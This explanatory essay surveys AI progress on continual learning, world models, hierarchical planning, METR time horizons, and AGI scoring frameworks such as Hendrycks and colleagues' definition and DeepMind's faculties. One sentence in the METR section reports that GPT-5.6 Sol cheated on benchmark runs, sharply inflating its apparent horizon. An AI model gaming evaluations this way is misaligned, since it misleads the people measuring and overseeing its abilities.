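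The critics' specific examples are no longer difficult for deep learning. In 2018 Marcus asked whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. He wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had even tried to answer such questions with deep learning. Any current chatbot can answer them. Copying an odd number, another of the critics' examples, is also trivial for an LLM, partly because a transformer applies the same connection strengths at every position and so doesn't have to learn the rule separately for each digit.

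Marcus's complaints about engineering have lasted longer. Researchers still can't interpret most of what a large network has learned. In 2017 a group at MIT 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern that made an image network classify it as a rifle, and engineers have since made networks harder to fool in this way but not immune. Better average accuracy doesn't solve these problems, because they concern the worst case. Marcus now says the key unknown about Astra's symbolic models is how robust they are.

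*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) suggests that its system's results came from many complementary choices in design and training rather than one missing ingredient. The system used an open language model, compressed to run on contest hardware, and scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. In the games, it kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, without having been trained on the test games. The lists of 2016 to 2019 had presented the gaps as separate research problems, some of them needing conceptual breakthroughs. Much of the progress since has come from training one general kind of network on far more data, then letting it reason for longer and store notes.

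## Continual learning, world models and planning, 2022 to 2026

As language models met more of the demands of 2016 to 2019, researchers wrote new lists of what they still lacked. Three items recur in these lists. Continual learning means learning new things after deployment without losing what was learned before. A world model is a system's internal model of how its surroundings change, which it uses to predict the results of actions. Hierarchical planning means planning in large steps first, then breaking each into smaller ones.

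### The new lists

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, published *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a design for a complete artificial mind. The paper names three challenges. Machines should learn to predict the world mostly by watching it, because trial and error in the real world is expensive and dangerous. They should reason in ways that fit gradient-based learning, which trains a neural network through small adjustments. They should also represent what they perceive and plan at several levels of detail. LeCun had no working system, and in a ZDNET interview, *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he compared his paper to the basic principles of rockets without the details of how to build one.

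In 2022 Richard Sutton, who had developed much of the theory of reinforcement learning, published the Alberta Plan with Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski. The plan sets out 12 steps, none of them about language, toward building an agent that learns continually and has no separate training period. In one of the later steps, the agent picks out a feature of its experience, makes reaching it a subtask, and learns a way of behaving, called an option, that gets there. It then learns what the option leads to and plans with that knowledge.

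AI2050, a $125 million programme funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, asked what problems people would have to solve by 2050 for AI to turn out well. Manyika's *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, last updated in June 2023, lists ten. Only the first is mainly about capabilities that AI lacks, such as generalisation, causal reasoning and proposing new scientific theories.

In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on these problems up to January 2023. They wrote that most systems completely lacked persistence (keeping a saved state between sessions), range (long time horizons and hierarchical plans) and continual learning. They also thought there was a good chance that many of their claims about AI's limits would be out of date within one or two years.

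Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in January 2025 that models still lacked reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory. He wanted them to invent scientific hypotheses as well as prove existing ones, and has since talked about continual learning and world models. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes a test he proposed in February 2026. A machine given only the science known before 1901 would have to work out Einstein's 1905 papers without hints.

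In November 2025, a sceptic gave the most pessimistic list of problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. The sceptic argued that language models had made no progress on any of the six, and that larger models would not help because each problem needs new basic research.

| List | Continual learning | World models | Hierarchical planning |
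|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022 | Not one of the three challenges | Learn to predict the world by watching | Plans at several levels of detail |
| Alberta Plan, 2022 | Learning never stops | Learn what each option leads to | Subtasks the agent sets itself |
| Leech and colleagues, 2024 | Missing | Open question whether networks can learn causal models | Missing |
| Hassabis, 2025 | Missing | Missing | Missing |
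| Sceptic, 2025 | No progress | No progress on learning from video | No progress |

### Why learning overwrites what a network knows

A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same connection strengths, so adjusting them for a new fact can damage an old one. This can happen even in a network with only two inputs, which multiplies each input by a connection strength and adds the results.

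1. The network has learned fact A, that inputs of 1 and 1 should give 1. Both strengths are 0.5, and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.
2. It now trains on fact B, that inputs of 1 and 0 should give 0. Its output is 0.5, so training lowers the first strength to 0. The second input is 0, so the second strength doesn't affect the error and stays at 0.5.
3. Tested on fact A again, the network outputs 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, which is wrong.

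The network could have stored both facts, since strengths of 0 and 1 satisfy both. Alternating between A and B during training would find those values, but training on B alone includes no check on whether the network still gets A right. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this effect, which became known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. Developers of LLMs can limit it by mixing old data with new, but that takes a lot of computation, so they normally leave a model's connection strengths fixed between versions.

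One way around the problem is to put new information into the text the model is reading, which overwrites nothing and lets the model use a new fact at once. But standard attention compares each word with every earlier one, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the comparisons. The text also has to fit in the model's context window. A window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, and a new employee who reads and hears 30,000 words a day would fill it in 25 days. In remarks published in June 2026, Hassabis argued that long context can't provide long-term intelligence, and that agents also need memory, a way of consolidating it, and protection against forgetting.

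Agents can also save notes and search them later. The store can grow almost without limit, and people can read and correct it. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) found that such systems remember much more, but the memory stays largely outside the model. The agent has to recognise that something is worth writing down, and later that it is worth looking up, which is Bar-Hillel's problem of relevance again. Notes also work better for facts than for skills such as playing the violin, which nobody could do just by reading notes on their earlier lessons.

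Updating the connection strengths would let a model absorb skills as well. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a penalty for changing connections that old tasks depend on. Training then minimises

loss on the new data + *λ* Σ *F*<sub>*i*</sub> (*w*<sub>*i*</sub> − *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*)<sup>2</sup>

where *w*<sub>*i*</sub>* is the old strength of connection *i*, *F*<sub>*i*</sub> is its importance to the old tasks, and *λ* sets how strongly to protect them. In the two-input example, this would leave the first strength somewhere between 0 and 0.5, and the network would get both facts partly wrong. The penalty treats each connection separately, so it takes no account of the fact that raising the second strength would make up for lowering the first.

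Models forget less when training changes fewer of their connections. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues gave a language model a large bank of memory slots and, for each new fact, updated only the slots that the model used much more for that fact than for ordinary text. After learning the new facts, the model scored 11% lower on a test of older knowledge, compared with 89% lower after ordinary training on the same facts.

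Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write its own training material from a passage, train on it, and then answer questions about the passage without seeing it. The model got 47% right, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But its accuracy on earlier passages fell as it trained on new ones.

Networks can also lose the ability to learn. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported training a standard network to distinguish two kinds of picture, then another two, and so on. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th. Continually resetting a few little-used units prevented the decline.

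All of these experiments used fairly small models. In 2025, *A Definition of AGI* scored GPT-5 near zero on storing long-term memories, and in August 2026 Akinrele and colleagues still considered continual adaptation an unresolved problem.

### Predicting the world

An LLM can assign a probability to every possible next token because there are only perhaps 100,000 of them, but a video frame has far too many possible states for that. A network could instead be trained to predict a single frame as close as possible to the real one, but its prediction will be blurry when the outcome is uncertain. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the frame with the smallest average squared error shows a faint ball on each side, which matches neither outcome.

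LeCun's answer in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* is to predict a summary of what comes next. He calls the design a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA:

1. An encoder turns what the system has seen into a list of numbers.
2. Another encoder does the same for the part it hasn't seen yet.
3. A predictor estimates the second list from the first, and training reduces the error.

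In a video of a street, the encoders can keep the position of a car and discard the movement of leaves. But the system could also give every video the same list of numbers, which would make its predictions perfectly accurate but useless. Engineers prevent this by, for instance, requiring the numbers to differ between videos or making the second encoder a slowly changing average of the first.

A robot can plan with such a model if the predictor also takes an action as input. The robot encodes a picture of the goal, predicts the results of many sequences of actions, and carries out the first action of the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal. Then it looks again and replans.

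Meta tried this in June 2025 with V-JEPA 2, a successor to the network that could pick out physically impossible events. It learned from over a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in unfamiliar labs used it to pick up and move new objects, succeeding in 65% to 80% of attempts. Planning an action took about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a model that predicted video. However, the researchers supplied pictures of the intermediate goals, so people did the hierarchical part of the planning.

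Predicting pictures has also worked better than LeCun expected. Modern video generators avoid the blur by picking one possible future at random instead of averaging over all of them. In August 2025, Google DeepMind's Genie 3 could turn a written description into a scene for a user to explore for a few minutes at 24 frames a second. Many such generators first compress each picture into a shorter list of numbers, so the two approaches overlap in practice.

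An agent can practise inside a learned model. In September 2025 Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap introduced Dreamer 4, which learned a model of the video game *Minecraft* from recordings of people playing and then trained only inside that model. In the real game it mined a diamond in less than 1% of attempts, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

Whether LLMs learn world models from text is a separate question. In their 2024 update, Leech and colleagues said the idea that LLMs pick up only superficial correlations had been disproved. They also noted that performance on most tasks seemed to drop by 20% to 60% on new problems, which suggests that much of the apparent reasoning was recall.

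A network can also predict well with an inaccurate world model. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on directions for taxi rides in New York, and it gave valid routes almost every time. But the street map implied by its answers included impossible roads, and when the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%. Because that transformer was small and trained only on taxi rides, the rules that GPT-6 Astra worked out for the ARC-AGI-3 games, which were accurate enough for it to win, are better evidence about current models.

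### Why errors compound

The calculation for the coffee-making robot is even less forgiving when tasks are longer. On the same assumptions (independent steps and no recovery from mistakes), an agent that gets 99% of its steps right will finish a 100-step task with a probability of

0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37

or 37% of the time. It will finish a 1,000-step task about 0.004% of the time. To finish that longer task even half the time, it would have to get 99.93% of its steps right.

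LeCun has used the same calculation to criticize LLMs. He argues that each word adds a chance of leaving the set of good answers, so long answers should nearly always go wrong. The weakness in this argument is its assumption that a model can't recover from a mistake, since a model can notice an error and go back.

Hierarchical planning makes this easier by giving the agent places to check its work. Suppose the 100 steps fall into ten stages of ten steps, and the agent can tell when a stage has failed and retry it once. Each stage succeeds 90.4% of the time without a retry and 99.1% of the time with one allowed. The whole task then succeeds 91% of the time, even though the individual steps are no more reliable. Minsky valued subgoals in 1961 because they shorten the search, but they also keep mistakes from spreading.

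In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had a language model solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Fresh copies of the model voted on each move until one answer was far enough ahead. If each vote is right 99% of the time and the votes are independent, requiring a lead of four votes gives a wrong move only about once in 96 million. But the researchers had told the model the strategy for the puzzle, so the experiment demonstrated execution rather than planning.

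A model's mistakes are not always independent of one another. In 2025 Akshit Sinha and colleagues found that models made more errors when their input already contained their own earlier errors. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this.

### How long a task agents can finish

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is METR's 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an agent is predicted to complete with 50% probability. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. It runs the agent six times on each task, fits a curve of the agent's success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

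In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives later values from METR's data:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
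| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

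This was faster than some well-informed people had expected. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 40 hours near the top of the likely range. By early March, that forecast already looked much too conservative to Cotra (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

An accumulation of random slips can't fully explain why agents fail. If every hour of a task carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, because 0.8 is roughly the cube root of 0.5. In the table, the 80% horizon is five to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, succeeded every time on a third of tasks of about that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that fails the same task six times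 out of six probably lacks a particular skill that more care at each step wouldn't supply.

The exact horizons are uncertain, partly because only five of the 228 tasks behind the table take people 16 hours or more. Cheating can also make a score meaningless. Metavert reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if METR left them out, and more than 270 hours if METR counted them as successes.

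ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human task times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A tenfold increase in the time horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of progress, though. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

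Agents do much worse in ordinary work, as OpenAI's results on its own research tasks showed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such company data with time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% success, the estimated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's.

Much of this gap arises because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can usually score them, whereas real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. METR's testers also lacked that background, so a task METR rates at two hours might take an experienced employee much less time.

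The November update added tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a good choice of research direction is harder to reward than a program that passes its tests.

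### Has there been no progress?

The sceptic's claim about hierarchical planning is wrong if it refers to the capability. An agent that finishes week-long software tasks half the time must be breaking them into parts and keeping track of those parts. The claim is more defensible if it refers to a method, such as the Alberta Plan's options, because LLMs have no separate mechanism for learning actions at different levels. The sceptic's example was making a sandwich, which includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen without stepping on the cat. LLMs can plan these steps, but robots still have trouble with physical ones such as avoiding the cat.

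The claim is closest to the truth for continual learning. Long context and notes have made forgetting less of a handicap, but they don't change the model itself, and the promising methods for updating it have worked only on a small scale.

Learning from video has advanced mainly through systems that are not language models, such as V-JEPA 2 and Genie 3. This is literally consistent with the claim, but it undermines the conclusion that AGI is as far away as ever. Results on ARC-AGI-3 are strong evidence of progress on generalisation. LLMs still need far more training data than people do, though they now learn new games from little practice.

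Reliability has improved too. The best 80% horizon in the table nearly quadrupled in five months. But some jobs need 99.999% reliability, and METR doesn't publish even a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks. A rough extrapolation of the curve for Claude Mythos Preview puts its 99% horizon at about three minutes, though METR warns that such figures are very sensitive to faulty tasks.

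The sceptic also distrusts benchmarks and would judge progress by the research itself. Results on judgment tasks give this view some support, but a reader who ignores every measurement can't tell slow progress from none.

### Present methods or new ones

LeCun thinks LLMs will not lead to human-level intelligence, and announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start a company that builds world models. One of his arguments is that a four-year-old has taken in roughly as much data through sight as there is in all the text used to train a large LLM. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerves carry two megabytes a second, that comes to about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. But most of what reaches the eye repeats what was there a moment before, and children born blind also grow up to be intelligent, which makes the comparison less persuasive.

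Sutton raised a different objection in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that LLMs learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen, and have no goal in the world that would make one outcome better than another. Two months later, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research because models still generalise far worse than people.

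Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the best-known defender of the other view. He told Patel in February 2026 that continual learning might not be a barrier. He argued that models learn a great deal in training and more from their context, and he regarded lengthening that context as mainly an engineering problem.

Hassabis has moved towards this side but has not fully joined it. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that in April he named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, and that by October he expected AGI in two to three years instead of three to five. He expected difficult problems but no insurmountable ones. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) reports that DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome.

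Two of the three things Hassabis named in January 2025, reasoning and hierarchical planning, improved greatly in under two years, mostly through more training of the same general kind. This weakens the sceptics' case against expecting AGI within a few years, which is that several research problems remain unsolved, some of them for decades, and that extending a trend without knowing its cause is no better than guessing. Long-term memory, the third, may not improve the same way, since notes and long context work around the problem instead of solving it. Even if it needs a new method, the wait could be short, because AI systems now do part of the research.

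The two sides are also closer in practice than in interviews. Sutton wrote in 2019 that general methods that use more computation work best in the end, and supporters of LLMs often quote this. Sutton replies that LLMs depend on a limited supply of human text, while experience never runs out. Developers already train LLMs on the results of the models' own attempts at mathematics and programming, which is a form of learning from experience. If developers find a way to continue that training after deployment, LLMs will meet one of Sutton's main requirements.

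## Scoring AI systems against human cognitive abilities

Researchers who say that AI lacks continual learning or hierarchical planning usually don't specify how large the gap is, or how much a system's other abilities are worth without the missing one. The 2012 roadmap had a rough scale for progress, but its contributors couldn't make it precise. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors published *A Definition of AGI*, which assigns points to every item on a list. It defines AGI as AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and a system that fully meets this standard scores 100%. The items come mainly from psychologists' research on intelligence tests.

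### The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Later psychologists found the same pattern across nearly all mental tests. Spearman attributed it to a single general factor, *g*, which each test reflects to some degree. That degree is called the test's loading. If two tests had only *g* in common, their correlation would be the product of their loadings. For example, a vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and a general-knowledge test with a loading of 0.7 would correlate at 0.56.

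If the two tests actually correlate at 0.75, they probably both depend on something else, such as what people learn from reading. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding such groups of related tests in a large table of correlations.

Raymond Cattell used this kind of evidence to distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up. John Horn added more abilities. In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test results and arranged human abilities in three layers, with *g* at the top, a small number of broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. Psychologists later merged this work into the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which has about 16 broad abilities and has shaped most major intelligence tests.

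The broad abilities also change differently with age. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that processing speed peaks at about 18 or 19, while crystallized knowledge can keep growing well into old age.

### Ten domains worth 10% each

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted CHC theory's broad abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each. They left out touch and movement because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the body. Kevin McGrew, one of the theory's main developers, was a coauthor.

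| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put four made-up words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
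| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film from last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, or answer factual questions without inventing anything | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
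| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain has several parts, and a system usually earns the points for a part by passing a threshold. Common sense, for example, is worth 2 points, which a system earns by scoring above 85% on a benchmark about everyday physical situations and above 80% on one about everyday moral judgments, without using a search engine. There is no partial credit, so a system that scores 84% on the first benchmark gets no points for common sense.

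Science is also worth 2 points. A system earns one point for top marks in the American Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry or biology, and another for top marks in a second of these subjects. Secondary-school students take these exams for university credit. A third subject adds no points, because the standard is an educated person rather than a panel of specialists. Winograd schemas now count towards a single point in reading.

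Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. The definition therefore goes out of date more slowly than a benchmark and is harder to train for. However, two careful graders could give the same system different totals.

The ten domains carry equal weight, but the abilities inside them don't. Speed is worth 10 points, while planning is worth 1 and common sense, which McCarthy worked on for about half a century, is worth 2.

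Some weaknesses also lower a model's scores in more than one domain. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when they received the puzzles as text instead of images. Their lower scores on the image version probably reflect weak vision rather than weak reasoning, but they count against reasoning. GPT-5's weak vision also lowered its scores for working memory and speed, so better vision alone could raise its scores in four domains.

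Long-term memory storage was the only domain in which both models scored zero. The tasks require a system to remember, without a reminder, what a user told it on an earlier day. Hendrycks and colleagues call using a very long context window for this a "capability contortion", a strength in one area that hides a weakness in another. Khoja (one of the co-authors) and Hiscott thought this was the only domain that needed a breakthrough, and that ordinary research and engineering would probably close the other gaps.

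Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's article, Khoja reported greater confidence because of newer models.

In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The leading models of late 2026 would almost certainly do better than GPT-5's 57%. For example, GPT-5 got no credit for adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback, and ARC-AGI-3 tests GPT-6 Astra on much the same skill.

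### What an average hides

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, so a system with full marks in nine domains and none in memory scores 90%. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the total zero. The harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, is lowered even more by low scores. The table shows this system's total under each of the three rules as its memory improves.

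| Memory score | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% | 9% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% |

The geometric mean is too sensitive to small changes near zero, since one correct answer in a hundred on the memory test would raise the total from 0 to 63%.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, by Fares Fourati, avoids choosing a single rule. It uses a formula that covers all three:

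AGI<sub>*p*</sub> = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>10</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / 10)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

where *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>10</sub> are the domain scores. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean, while the geometric mean is the limit as *p* approaches 0. Fourati averages the result over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4 from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58%, its total in an earlier version of the scores, to 24%.

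The paper also gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, which would be zero if the calculation didn't replace a zero with a tiny positive number.

Fourati supports the lower figure, 24%, by comparing it to the 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support because the two percentages have no established common scale. A benchmark score can also rise quickly without any change in long-term memory.

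Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system with no memory and a system with no speed both lose 10 points. But a slow system can still learn and reason if it has enough time, while one that retains nothing can't build on its experience.

Reynolds would instead weight each ability by how central it is to intelligence. Between 60% and 90% of the weight would come from how strongly the ability loads on *g* in people, and the rest from judgments about which abilities depend on which. Reynolds's illustrative weights include 14% for reasoning, 7% for memory storage and 6% for speed.

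These weights make the original problem slightly worse. The system with nine perfect domains and no memory would score 93% instead of 90%, and a system that lacked only speed would score 94%. GPT-5 would rise from 57% to 64%. Reynolds offers the numbers only as a starting point, but loadings on *g* are a poor basis for the memory weight. They show how test-takers' scores vary together, and very few test-takers have no long-term memory at all.

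The choice of weights can matter much more than this. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC theory but gives half the total to sensing and movement. A system with perfect cognitive scores and no body would get 50% on that measure but could get 100% on the one by Hendrycks and colleagues.

They had anticipated part of Reynolds's criticism. They acknowledge in their paper that equal weights are one choice among many, and warn that a system scoring 90% could have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. Their definition also requires 100% for AGI, which means a perfect score in every domain under any of the weights or averaging rules. The dispute is therefore about how to interpret lower scores, which matters for forecasts like Khoja's because a system could pass 95% with only 60% for memory storage.

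A person can lose the ability to store new memories and still reason well. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards, Molaison could hold a conversation but would forget it within minutes. Two years later he scored 112 on an intelligence test, when the average was 100, yet he depended on other people's care for the rest of his life. The test measured his reasoning accurately but did not detect the disability that would have kept him from learning almost any new job.

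Reynolds also proposes testing systems more than once, which is a better idea. An examiner would teach a system something new, then test it in fresh sessions one, three and seven days later, without notes or the earlier conversation. A system that scores 80% straight after the lesson and then 60%, 40% and 20% has kept 75%, 50% and 25% of what it learned, an average of 50%. This measures the missing ability directly, whatever weight that ability gets in the total score.

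Banning notes is debatable, since people rely on notebooks and calendars too. Reynolds accepts outside tools if the system can cope reasonably well when they fail. In two invented examples, one system's score for retrieving information falls from 80% to 65% without its tools, and another's falls from 80% to 20%. Reynolds would count the tools as an extension of the first system's abilities but as a substitute for abilities the second lacks. Someone deciding whether to use the second system, though, would also need to consider how often its tools fail.

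### Comparing systems with samples of people

Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026 has no total score. Burnell and colleagues describe eight basic faculties:

- perception;
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions;
- attention;
- learning;
- memory;
- reasoning;
- metacognition, or monitoring and controlling one's own thinking;
- executive functions, such as planning and switching between approaches.

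They add problem solving and social cognition, two faculties that combine these. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten to fail at some tasks most people can do.

To measure a system, examiners would first give it a range of private tests for each faculty. They would then give the same tests, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The system's score on each faculty would be the share of people it outperforms. A system that outperformed 620 of 1,000 people on attention, for instance, would be at the 62nd percentile.

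One possible milestone is to score above the human median on all ten faculties. This is much harder than matching an average person, because few people are above the median on everything. If the faculties were independent of one another, only one person in 1,024 would be. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, which raises the share, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would be only about one person in 11.

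Percentiles also depend on how much people's scores vary. If nearly everyone scores between 97% and 99% on an easy test, a system that scores 95% will rank below almost all of them, although the difference may not matter in practice.

Burnell and colleagues separate learning from memory, while Hendrycks and colleagues combine the two under memory storage. Suppose a chatbot learns the rules of an invented game during a conversation and plays well, but can't play it the next day. In their 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues would say that the chatbot learned the game but failed to remember it. A score of zero for memory storage wouldn't show that the chatbot had been able to learn the game. Burnell and colleagues admit that learning and memory may be hard to test separately.

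Burnell and colleagues also count knowledge of the world as part of memory, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as a separate domain. This could bring back the averaging problem within a single faculty. An LLM knows far more facts than any person, so if examiners averaged its memory tests, it might score well even if it remembered nothing from yesterday. Burnell and colleagues do not specify how to combine the tests within a faculty.

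They do not count speed as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They would measure it separately for every kind of task. A slow response and a missing memory would then appear as different problems, as Reynolds wanted, and no one would have to decide how many points each is worth.

The paper by Burnell and colleagues presents three hypothetical profiles and no results for any real system. When the framework appeared, good tests were especially scarce for five of its ten faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Alongside the paper, Google therefore launched a $200,000 contest for new tests of these five, with results due in June 2026.

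### Counting milestones instead

A simpler way to track progress is to list achievements and tick them off. One public checklist has 82 milestones on the way to AGI, from winning at tic-tac-toe to coordinating huge numbers of people. Its maintainer last updated it in November 2026, ticking off 11 more milestones for a total of 28, or 34%.

Milestones are easy to understand, and many are easy to check. The list also covers physical work, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out. It includes Wozniak's coffee test and Nilsson's employment test, neither of which is marked as met yet.

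But the ticks belong to dozens of different machines, including IBM's chess computer, a robot that cuts hair, and a painting robot from 2013. If someone built a separate machine for each remaining entry, the list would be complete and there might still be no AGI. Both cognitive frameworks avoid this problem by testing one system on everything.

The percentage also depends on how finely the maintainer divides each subject. Looking after children of various ages has five entries, and creating a cryptocurrency has four, one for each level of market value. Some entries have little to do with intelligence. One ticked milestone is the sale of a computer-generated image for more than $100,000, although the price doesn't measure what the program could do. Another, still unticked, is a robot that can bear a human child, a physical ability that about half of all people lack.

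### Differences between people and needs of machines

CHC theory comes from studying how people differ, so it can miss abilities that everyone has. If everyone in a study could recognise a chair equally well, this ability would not correlate with any other, and factor analysis would not find it. A machine might still lack it. Designers of intelligence tests can also leave out many basic abilities because they can assume that test-takers can see, follow instructions and remember recent events.

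The tests also rely on human abilities being correlated. A vocabulary test covers only a few dozen words, but a person's score is a fairly good guide to much broader knowledge. Such inferences are less safe for machines. A person who could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could almost certainly read a clock with hands. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that a Google model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad, but the best model on a test of reading such clocks got 50.1% right, compared with 90.1% for people.

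Researchers have also looked for a general factor in AI models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analyses scores on 14 benchmarks from 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 of the models had scores on all five main benchmarks, because some tests did not exist when the older models came out and developers stopped reporting others for newer models.

Even complete data would be hard to interpret. *A Definition of AGI* cites research showing that models' abilities are closely related to the computing power used to train them. Larger models may do better on every test for much the same reason that older children do. A general factor among models could therefore mostly reflect their size, and it wouldn't show that their abilities depend on each other the way people's do.

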